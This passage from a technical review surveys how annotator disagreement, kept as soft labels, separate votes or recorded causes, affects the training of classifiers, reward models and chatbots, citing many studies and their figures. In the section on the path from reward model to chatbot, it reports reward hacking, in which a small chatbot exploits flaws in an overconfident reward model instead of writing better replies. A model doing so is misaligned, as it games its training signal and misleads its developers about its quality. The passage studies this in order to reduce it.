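The majority label pushes the model above 90% confidence, while the other two targets pull it down equally. If the developer adds the five votes instead of averaging them, the gradient is five times as large, at 1.5. A smaller learning rate cancels this difference when every item has five raters, but an item with ten raters would still count twice as much as one with five. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by dividing each item's total loss by its number of votes.

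Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that if training uses one randomly chosen vote per item on each pass, the average gradient equals the soft-label gradient. Individual steps vary more, by 1 − Σp², where p is each label's share of the votes. This is zero for a unanimous vote and 0.48 for a 3 to 2 vote. Separate votes and soft labels contain the same information about the disagreement, so any advantage of separate votes must come from this randomness or some other detail of training.

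They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many human labels each. They trained the models on 8,000 photographs, with only the votes as labels, and evaluated them on the rest.

| Training target | Cross-entropy against the human votes (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% |
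| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One random vote per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |

The last two are statistically indistinguishable, as expected from the proof. Both predict the spread of human answers much better than the majority-label model, but are only about one point more accurate. Label smoothing, which gives a little probability to every other answer without using the votes, closes nearly half the cross-entropy gap between majority and soft labels. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, closes about four-fifths. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making predictions less certain in general.

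As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the votes for a different image, and accuracy fell to 12%. This drop doesn't show that the pattern of disagreement matters, because the shuffling also gave images the wrong majority label, such as "truck" for a cat. To test the pattern separately, they could have shuffled votes only among images with the same majority label.

Random votes may have a slight advantage over soft labels when panels are small. With five votes per image, cross-entropy was 0.560 for random votes and 0.586 for soft labels (lower is better). Single votes did better in all 12 comparisons, which covered three ways of presenting them and four panel sizes. But each comparison had only five training runs, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple testing. The randomness may keep the model from fitting a rough estimate such as 3 to 2 too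 closely.

Soft labels can also look better than they are when the developer compares them with old labels, because collecting more votes corrects some wrong majority labels, which would improve a model even without soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. The majority label changed for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of computer-generated ones.

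Pavlovic and colleagues then trained models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same new votes. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, one network matched the original label 69.8% of the time when trained on the new majority labels, and 73.7% or 74.7% when trained on two versions of soft labels. The simplest network matched it 58.0% of the time with majority labels, and 58.9% or 57.1% with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that soft labels helped more with calibration, meaning how closely the model's probabilities matched people's uncertainty, especially on difficult images. People could answer "unsure", but the models did not receive the reasons.

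Wei and colleagues' theory supports keeping raters' votes separate when raters are few or often wrong. If five independent raters are each wrong 45% of the time, their majority is still wrong 41% of the time, so majority voting discards information while removing few errors. However, the theory compares upper limits on error and, like Dawid-Skene, assumes that every item has one true label.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites an extensive comparison in which soft labels and separate votes outperformed more complex methods.

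### Where the categories enter

With recorded causes, the developer can choose a different target for each version of the 3 to 2 split over reply B:

| Cause | What to change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation error by one clinician who voted "safe" | Correct the vote, or drop it if the clinician is unavailable | 80% unsafe if corrected, 75% if dropped |
| Guideline ambiguity | Keep the soft label until someone settles the rule, then collect new votes | 60% unsafe for now |
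| Values that differ between lasting groups | Train one output per group | Unsafe for the caution-first group, safe for the engagement-first group |
| Values that differ without lasting groups | Keep the soft label | 60% unsafe |
| Underspecification | Add a third answer, "insufficient information" | Insufficient information |

The developer should drop an annotator's vote only when there is evidence of a mistake. Dropping it because four colleagues disagree would amount to majority voting. This follows Kraus and Kroll's advice to repair errors and unclear guidelines but keep disagreement that comes from people's beliefs.

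The third answer, "insufficient information", means that facts are missing, whereas a 50–50 prediction could mean that clinicians have all the facts and still disagree. To learn this answer, the classifier also needs complete versions of similar prompts, or it may learn that every question about antidepressants lacks information.

If the category is uncertain, the target can reflect that. In the earlier calculation, about 63% of the disputes that coders flagged as underspecified really were, so the developer could give "insufficient information" a target of 0.63 and divide the remaining 0.37 according to the votes, with 0.22 for "unsafe" and 0.15 for "safe". The votes would then still affect the target if coders had flagged the dispute by mistake.

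No experiment has tested this table as a whole. The studies below test parts of it, mostly with votes alone.

### Predicting which items are contested

Jiang and de Marneffe also trained models to predict disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. They took the training labels from votes and used their ten disagreement categories only to analyse the models' errors afterwards.

One model chose between "follows", "contradicts", "neither" and "complicated". A second could choose any combination of the first three. The researchers kept only the 5,482 items with clear agreement or clear disagreement. For items with 100 votes, clear agreement meant more than 80 votes for one answer, and clear disagreement meant fewer than 60 for every answer. For items with five votes, they kept those with a unanimous vote and those where two answers each got at least two votes.

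The researchers trained the comparison model on soft labels using mixup. They counted every answer to which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.2 as a prediction. They measured performance with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and wrongly flagged ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each answer.

| Result on 1,956 test items | Soft-label model | Jiang and de Marneffe's model |
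|---|---|---|
| Four answers: macro-F1 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Four answers: F1 for "complicated" | 48.8 | 62.3 |
| Combinations: exact match, items with one valid answer | 77.9% | 69.2% |
| Combinations: exact match, items with two valid answers | 30.2% | 46.2% |

Training directly on the categories of answer predicted those categories better than training on soft labels did, unsurprisingly, because the soft-label model's predictions had to pass through a fixed cutoff that its training didn't optimise. The combination model also found more disagreement partly by listing more answers, which made it worse on items where people agreed.

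"Complicated" was the hardest of the four answers to learn. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute this to its very different causes, which include vague words and missing context. Dividing it by cause might make it easier to learn, but they didn't try this. Label quality also mattered, since F1 for "complicated" was 68.3 on items with 100 votes and 60.5 on items with five.

### Separating groups from noise

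*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) addresses the third row of the table. Its statistical model is meant to remove careless votes while keeping the views of a minority group. The model assumes that each group has one true answer to each item, and that a rater either gives the group's answer or ignores the item and answers out of habit. It estimates how often each rater does each of these. Its inputs are votes and group membership, with no recorded causes of disagreement.

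For example, suppose a group's only rater on an item votes "safe", and that careless votes are equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe". If this rater is careful 90% of the time, there is a 95% probability that the group's answer is "safe". If the rater is careful only 20% of the time, the probability is 60%. If everyone else voted "unsafe", majority vote would discard this rater's answer in both cases.

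The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and five votes on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote and the other standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's true answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' carefulness correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model without groups. However, the simulated data matched NUTMEG's assumption that raters in the same group always agree except when they are careless.

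NUTMEG needs many more votes per item when the minority group is small. Five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of raters, but NUTMEG needed more than 15 when it made up 10%. With five random raters per item, about 59% of items have no rater from a 10% minority.

Ivey and colleagues then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race and education. None of the raters in the test data had appeared in the training data. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's spread of answers better than those trained on majority vote, MACE or separate raters' votes. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference.

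The NUTMEG classifiers had one output per group, while the majority-vote classifier had a single output. Some of the gain on politeness could therefore come from modelling groups separately rather than from removing careless votes. A comparison with a classifier trained on each group's majority vote would have separated these effects. The mixed results also suggest that demographics are useful only when they correlate with the disagreement. If an engagement-first psychiatrist is in a mostly caution-first group, NUTMEG will tend to treat that person's votes as careless.

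A developer who does not know the relevant groups could look for them in the votes. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured agreement between every pair of raters and used a clustering algorithm to group those who agreed most. They took a majority vote inside each cluster, trained a classifier on the clusters' labels, and combined its predictions by a second majority vote. The models received votes and anonymous rater numbers, but not the raters' demographics or the causes of their disagreement.

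The study covered 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, but only 15 had enough raters to cluster. In the others, the same few people labelled everything, so each person was treated as a cluster. On the 15, the published macro-F1 scores average 52.7 for majority vote, 57.2 for a model with one output per rater and 64.1 for a model with one output per cluster. The cluster model scored higher than majority vote on all 15 datasets and higher than the per-rater model on 11. It may have an advantage over the per-rater model when raters label unequal amounts, as in the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, where one of the 11 raters supplied 7,982 labels and another 676.

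The size of the clusters' lead over majority vote is less convincing. In that Nigerian Pidgin dataset, 55% of texts are negative. A classifier that always answered "negative" would have an average F1 of 23.7 (about 71 for that answer and zero for the other two), and the majority-vote classifier scored 23.5. Its scores for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also almost equal those of a constant answer, so it probably learned none of the three tasks. Without these datasets, the clusters' average lead falls from 11.4 points to 5.8.

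The test labels were majority votes, so the remaining gain is in predicting the majority's answer and doesn't show that the clusters represent minorities better. A cluster can also form because its members make similar mistakes, and giving it a separate output then preserves those mistakes.

### Political tweets and a shared competition

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, which looked for arguments with an unstated part, also compared training targets. It trained the same language model on majority labels and then on soft labels, which were the probabilities the Dawid-Skene method gave each answer, not simple vote shares. The model received neither causes of disagreement nor the annotators' difficulty ratings.

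On 149 test tweets, macro-F1 rose from 0.647 to 0.676, and the share of enthymemes that the model found rose from 60.8% to 70.6%, or about five more out of 51. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, macro-F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.694, but the share of enthymemes found fell from 67.1% to 64.8%. The paper attributes the improvement on the test tweets to ambiguous cases that majority vote suppresses, but the larger sample doesn't support this.

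The researchers also trained the two models with different losses. The majority-label model used a cross-entropy that gave more weight to the rarer answer, while the soft-label model used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't isolate the effect of disagreement. Training both models with the same loss would have been a better test.

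Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition in which fifteen teams predicted the spread of answers, individual raters' answers, or both. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, whether two questions meant the same thing, and the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*. All four included votes and some information about the raters. The last two also included the raters' written explanations, which are the closest thing in these experiments to a record of why raters disagreed.

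Three teams used the explanations, and they took the top places for predicting individual answers on both datasets that had them. On *VariErr*, their error rates were 12.4%, 22.8% and 27.0%, compared with 34.5% for always predicting the most frequent answer. On the irony dataset, which had no explanations, the winner's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the same baseline, and no other team beat that baseline significantly. But *VariErr* had only four raters and the irony dataset had 506, so individual habits were also easier to learn on *VariErr*.

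An annotator's explanation gives their reason for choosing an answer, which may not be why annotators disagreed. It can also reveal the answer if it is included in the model's input for the item being predicted, and a deployed classifier would have no such explanation for a new reply. Explanations are therefore useful in practice only if they improve predictions on items that have none.

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, used a large language model and included examples of each rater's earlier answers in the prompt. The team found that these examples improved results greatly, while demographics made almost no difference. The top three teams all predicted individual answers first, then calculated the spread of answers from those predictions. On irony, though, a system that predicted the spread directly, without information about raters, tied for first place. All the raters in the test data also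 appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new clinician's answers.

The organisers provided only two baselines, random answers and the most frequent answer. They didn't include a classifier trained on majority labels, so the competition shows which methods predict disagreement well but not whether they improve on majority vote. Leonardelli and colleagues kept the baselines simple because strong ones may have discouraged teams in the first competition.

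### Using difficulty without losing the hard cases

A consensus difficulty score can change how much an item counts, when it is used in training, or whether the model answers at all. To weight items, the developer multiplies each one's loss by a number. Using 1 minus the entropy of the votes makes contested labels count less, but it gives very little weight to close votes. A unanimous item has a weight of 1, a 4 to 1 vote 0.28 and a 3 to 2 vote 0.03, so about 34 items with a 3 to 2 vote count as much as one unanimous item.

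Reducing the weight of contested examples could nearly remove the most important cases from training, such as the replies about suicide and self-harm that divided the psychiatrists. A classifier trained mainly on easy replies might have a good average score and still be unreliable on these. A soft label already represents a 3 to 2 vote as uncertain, so there is less need to reduce the example's weight as well.

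The cause and seriousness of the disagreement are better guides to an item's weight. A developer could reduce the weight of a suspected error until someone checks it, but keep full weight on an item where annotators differ in their values. If the choice of label could affect someone's health, the developer could raise the weight above that. A higher weight makes label quality more important, so these items should also get extra votes first.

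Another option is to start training with items that experts agree on and introduce contested ones later. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried this order with examples of hate speech, offensive language and abuse in prompts for four language models. They ranked the examples by the entropy of the votes and found that the order had a limited effect. The prompts did not include the causes of disagreement. The result is only weak evidence about ordering examples during training, because the study ordered them in prompts.

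A classifier that abstains passes the item to someone else instead of answering. If Jiang and de Marneffe's "complicated" answer had been treated as abstention in one run, the classifier would have abstained on 813 of the 1,956 test items, of which 492 were contested and 321 were not. It would have answered the other 1,143 items, including 279 contested ones that it treated as settled. It would therefore have missed 36% of the contested items despite abstaining on 42% of all items.

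A developer can catch more contested cases by lowering the threshold for abstaining, but this gives people more items to review. Accuracy on the remaining items will usually rise because they are easier, so the developer should also report how many items the classifier abstained on and what happened to them. A recorded cause could be more useful than a difficulty score, because if the cause is a missing dose, the chatbot can ask the user for it instead of passing the item to a clinician.

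## Training reward models and chatbots on preference pairs

If a reward model scores reply A far above reply B, the chatbot learns to write replies like A, whether the clinicians split 3 to 2 or agreed 5 to 0. Some developers keep every vote, hoping the reward model will learn to tell these cases apart. So far, keeping the votes has helped only a little, and how the model represents a reply's quality has mattered more.

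### Decisive scores for divided votes

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested each on 500 held-out pairs. Some used the Bradley-Terry loss. HelpSteer2 raters had scored each reply from 1 to 5, so for that dataset the researchers also tried regression, which predicts the score directly. They trained each kind of model once on aggregated labels and once with every rater's label as a separate example.

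The regression model trained on aggregated labels scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the better one. When some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. For pairs that most raters called a tie, it was 0.86 points.

Training on every vote made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the reply it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. But the model became no better at finding contested pairs. The researchers treated a small gap between the two replies' scores as a sign of disagreement and measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 with aggregated labels and 0.438 with every vote. Two much larger public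 reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400.

A small gap can mean either a near-tie or a sharp split among annotators. In the regression results, the gaps for contested pairs fell between those for agreed preferences and those for ties, so no single cutoff could separate contested pairs from both.

### A mean and a spread for each reply

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of likely human scores instead of a single score. In Zhang and colleagues' main version, each reply's score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the two replies' scores then has

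mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ accounts for the tendency of people who like one of two similar replies to like the other. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed cutoffs on the difference determine the rater's vote. Suppose the mean gap is 0.5, both standard deviations are 1, and ρ is 0.2. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, so its standard deviation is 1.26. A rater calls A much better if the difference is at least 1.5. This cutoff is (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.26 = 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, and about 21% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The last column repeats the calculation for two replies with the same means but standard deviations of only 0.3.

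| Vote | Difference in scores | Probability, both σ = 1 | Probability, both σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 1.5 or more | 0.21 | Under 0.01 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.16 | Under 0.01 |
| B much better | −1.5 or less | 0.06 | Under 0.01 |

A model that predicted only the means would treat these pairs alike, although more than a fifth of raters would choose B in one pair and almost none would in the other.

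Training brings the five probabilities closer to the shares of raters who cast each vote. To find contested pairs, the researchers then calculated

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

and treated low values as a sign of disagreement, with λ tuned on separate data. If λ were 1, the pair with wide spreads would score −1.5 and the pair with narrow ones −0.1.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it is better suited to a panel that finds a choice close than to a panel with two opposed camps. If three clinicians think A is much better and two think B is much better, the model can only approximate the split with a very large spread. For example, a mean gap of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10 would give 54% for "A much better", 34% for "B much better" and 12% for all the answers in between.

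For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a five-class model, which predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and can therefore have two peaks. They measured how divisive a reply was by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5. A reply gets the maximum, 0.25, if half of raters score it 1 and half score it 5, but zero if they split between 2 and 4. The measure therefore finds only extreme disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead draws many sample scores for each reply from a more flexible model. On HelpSteer2, the samples fell into separate clusters more often when raters disagreed strongly.

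### How well the models find contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues report preference accuracy, which is how often a model favours the reply that a rater chose, alongside detection of sharply contested pairs:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
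| Regression, aggregated labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, every vote | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model matched Bradley-Terry on accuracy and was clearly better at detection. The five-class model had the best detection on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate than Bradley-Terry. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply contested. At that rate, the 500 test pairs would include around 55 such pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.615 a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The improvement over Bradley-Terry is too large to be noise, but noise might explain the gap between the two distributional models on HelpSteer2.

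An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. If the detection scores follow bell curves of equal width, a developer who flagged the 20% of MultiPref pairs that look most divisive would catch about 31% of the sharply contested pairs. Only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be sharply contested, so removing them all from training would mostly remove ordinary pairs.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from predicting a spread. The new method learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, while Bradley-Terry learned only which reply won. The earlier mean-and-variance method also ignored ties and strength, and its results were much worse. But more detailed ratings weren't enough by themselves, because regression on every rater's 1-to-5 score had an AUROC of only 0.481.

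All of these models learned from votes, and none were trained on the ten causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified. A wide spread therefore indicates that people would probably disagree about a reply, but not whether they would disagree about its length or its safety. The experiment supports keeping votes, but it did not test whether recording causes would help.

Contested examples have been hard to detect in other studies too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that classifiers trained on soft labels were only 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC better than a simple word-frequency model at ranking contested comments. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many human ratings of each chatbot reply and found that reward models' scores matched those ratings less well when replies were similar in quality or raters disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable,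 since correlations shrink when replies differ little in quality.

### What A-or-B votes leave undetermined

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that if raters say only which reply they prefer, their votes can't determine both the mean and the spread of each reply's reward. Suppose reply A's reward has a mean of 0.5 and reply B's a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation. The model predicts that 64% of raters will choose A. It would still predict 64% if every mean and standard deviation were ten times as large, so no number of votes could show which set of values is right.

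Zhang and colleagues' cutoffs avoid this problem by fixing the scale. The larger numbers would then imply that about 92% of raters call one reply or the other much better, which their actual votes could disprove. A developer who plans to train this kind of model should therefore ask clinicians how strongly they prefer a reply and let them choose a tie.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each reply, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a reply above the low bar and 50% above the high one, the reply's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

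These labels came from other AI models. Reward models trained on MultiPref with the extra labels reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72% to 76% without them. The comparison favors the method, because the extra labels also gave its reward models another AI's opinion of each reply's quality, which the other models lacked. Clinicians could supply similar labels by saying whether each reply is acceptable and whether it is good.

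The same study compared soft labels with majority labels in otherwise identical Bradley-Terry models. PPE-P is another public test of reward models.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy with soft labels | Accuracy with majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

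Soft labels were more accurate for choosing the better reply in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference favoured majority labels, so neither target is reliably better. Soft labels usually gave better-calibrated probabilities, though not for the model trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Fang and colleagues also trained a small chatbot, with one billion parameters, to earn high scores from each reward model, and scored its replies with a separate, larger reward model. When the chatbot trained against the majority-label model or the mean-and-variance model without extra labels, the larger model's scores soon fell. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a chatbot exploits flaws in a reward model instead of writing better replies. They report no such rapid decline for the soft-label model.

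This is some of the most direct evidence that keeping annotators' votes can improve a chatbot. The reason may be that majority labels make reward models overconfident, which creates large score gaps for the chatbot to exploit. But the study used only one small chatbot, with one larger reward model as the judge. The judge gives each reply a single score, so the results can't show whether the chatbot served people with different preferences.

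The predicted spread can also change which replies the chatbot learns to write. Fang and colleagues ranked replies by a low percentile of their predicted scores instead of by the mean. The 10th percentile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, so a reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.28 and ranks below a reply with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 0.54. Ranking by lower percentiles selected replies that the larger reward model rated more highly. However, a developer who adopts this rule is also choosing how to handle disagreement, because on a question that divides clinicians it favours replies that few people dislike over replies that some people find much more useful.

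If the developer uses only the means, the chatbot still learns to aim for a single kind of reply. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diverse preferences can fail in this way when they end up selecting one target from several acceptable ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions instead of one. The share of functions that prefer a reply should match the share of raters who do, so after a 3 to 2 vote for A, three out of five functions would prefer A. Each function can guide a separate version of the chatbot. The developer doesn't need to know which camp each rater belongs to, but someone still has to decide which version a user gets.

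### Five ways of using the same toxicity ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested the choice on chatbots without a separate reward model. They recruited 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies. An uncensored language model had written the 1,761 replies in response to prompts about gender, and most replies received two to four ratings (3.1 on average). Participants rated each reply for toxicity on a five-point scale, along with four other qualities. Raters gave different scores about 85% of the time.

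The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1. The table shows how each method would treat ratings of 1, 2 and 5 for one reply. The last label count is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

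| Method | Label for ratings of 1, 2 and 5 | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 2 and 5 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with random tie-breaks | 1, 2 or 5, at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater only | Whichever came first | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | None | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that majority vote suppresses.

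Training set size is another possible explanation. Requiring full consensus left about one label for every 21 in the full set, which probably accounts for most of its poor result. Size could also explain why keeping every rating worked better than using only the first rater's, which are a smaller sample of the same ratings.

It doesn't explain why averaging did so much better than majority vote, because both produce one label per reply. Each average draws on everyone's rating, so it contains less noise. Majority vote worked poorly here because three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different scores, and the method then picks one at random. It performed almost the same as taking the first rater's score. Five clinicians choosing between A and B always produce a majority, so majority vote should waste less information in that case.

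Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides how far people differed. This also weakens the claim about disagreement, so the study mainly supports using all the ratings. The result fits Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's finding that separate votes and soft labels lead to similar models, though an average discards more information than a soft label does.

The experiment used an AI judge to measure toxicity, and the judge agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. Reducing toxicity is a reasonable goal, but a less toxic chatbot doesn't necessarily reflect the raters' range of views. The chatbots became less toxic with no obvious loss of general knowledge. Across the seven models, average accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 41.0% before training, 41.1% after training on every rating and 40.0% after training on majority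 labels.

The results also support recording how strongly people feel. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the scale reduced to three points, and 0.198 with only "agree" and "disagree". The agree/disagree version left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

### A treatment for each category

With recorded causes, the developer can change the training data in a way that suits each one. For the antidepressant pair, which starts with a 3 to 2 vote for A, the treatments might be:

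| Category | Treatment | Training data for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation error | Correct the vote | A 4 to 1 vote for A, which raises the best-fit score gap from 0.41 to 1.39 |
| Underspecification | Add a reply that asks for the missing fact | The question beats A and B when the dose is missing, and loses when the prompt gives it |
| Guideline ambiguity | Settle the rule and vote again | Only the votes under the new rule |
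| Missing expertise or evidence | Consult a specialist or a reliable source | The panel's votes after reading the answer |
| Taste | Add the user's preference to the prompt | The shorter reply wins for users who want brevity, and the longer one for users who want detail |
| Value disagreement | Have someone accountable choose a policy | A wins under a caution-first policy, even if most of the panel preferred B |
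| Cannot tell | Keep the votes | 60% A, 40% B |

No published study appears to have trained a reward model or chatbot on causes that experts assigned to their disagreements. The closest dataset is probably ToxiREX, in which Schouten and colleagues assigned causes to their own disagreements for analysis. The evidence for the treatments therefore comes from studies in which software inferred a cause or researchers tested part of a treatment without recorded causes.

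**Annotation error.** Several methods try to correct mistakes automatically. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each pair's label as a mixture of three possibilities: it is correct, it is reversed, or the pair is close to a tie. They estimate the mixture from the chatbot itself. Ordinary DPO calculates a margin, which measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one. PLC-DPO compares this margin with the recent average and divides by the recent standard deviation to get z. The weights are then proportional to

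correct: π₁ e^(z/a)

reversed: π₂ e^(−z/a)

tie: π₃ e^(−|z|/b)

where the πs are starting weights and a and b control how sharply the weights respond to z. With equal starting weights and a = b = 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a weight of 0.96 for "reversed" and 0.02 for each of the others. Training then mostly pushes the chatbot towards the reply that the rater rejected. Early in training, when the margins mean little, the method uses ordinary DPO.

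Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, an AI judge preferred PLC-DPO's replies to ordinary DPO's 60.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Reversing suspect labels accounted for most of the improvement in a test on one small model, where the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without reversal and to 57.6% without the tie option.

PLC-DPO can't distinguish a mistake from a sincere minority view. A clinician who puts engagement first may choose B when the rest of the data favours caution, and the method could reverse that vote as it would a misreading. The researchers caution that the weights do not verify which labels are true. The method also gives little weight to the possibility that a contested pair is a tie. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for contested pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called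 a tie. With equal starting weights, the formula can never make "tie" the most likely option.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 raters and gives less weight to those it finds unreliable. On the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval, this raised one model's win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% and another's from 26.4% to 28.8%. Like Dawid-Skene, it can wrongly treat raters who disagree on principle as unreliable. In Cho and colleagues' comparisons on other datasets, RE-PO won only 49.2% of the time against ordinary DPO. A record that P4 had missed the word "suddenly" would let a developer correct that vote and leave P5's alone, which neither method can do.

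**Underspecification.** Neither reply in the original pair asks for the dose, so reweighting the votes can't teach the chatbot to ask. Someone has to write or generate a third reply that does. As with the classifier, the training data also needs prompts that state the dose, so the chatbot learns when not to ask. If AI judges supply any of the new preferences, the developer should check the judges first, because Zhang and colleagues found that one judge marked down replies that asked for clarification.

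If annotators disagreed because a guideline was ambiguous, and the developer has since clarified it, the developer should train only on votes cast under the new wording. The earlier votes were judgments under a different rule, so pooling them with the new ones gives a misleading result. For example, if five clinicians voted 3 to 2 for A under the old rule and 5 to 0 under the new one, the pooled votes would show 80% support for A, when support was 60% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

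When annotators split 3 to 2 over length because their tastes differ, the developer can turn the split into two training examples, one for users who like short replies and one for users who like detail. The examples don't contradict each other if the reward model's input includes the user's preference. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow this kind of instruction, using versions of a text that make the same points at different lengths. Keeping the points the same helps because longer replies usually also contain more information, which makes it hard to tell whether a rater liked the length or the content.

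Written reasons can help identify disagreements about taste. If one clinician calls A "concise" and another calls B "thorough", taste is a likely cause. Raters explained their choices in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and a keyword search found that 31.2% of the explanations mentioned length or detail. But the instructions also affect which reasons raters give. Length came up more often for code, probably because the guidelines for code included checking whether it had enough comments.

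**Value disagreement.** Some developers might also prefer to adapt the chatbot to each user's values. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful they found 150 prompts, most of them borderline. Safety models predicted these ratings better when adapted to individual raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Ali and colleagues similarly found a lot of disagreement about toxicity within each gender, ethnic and political group they examined, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. Training one reward model per demographic group would therefore leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

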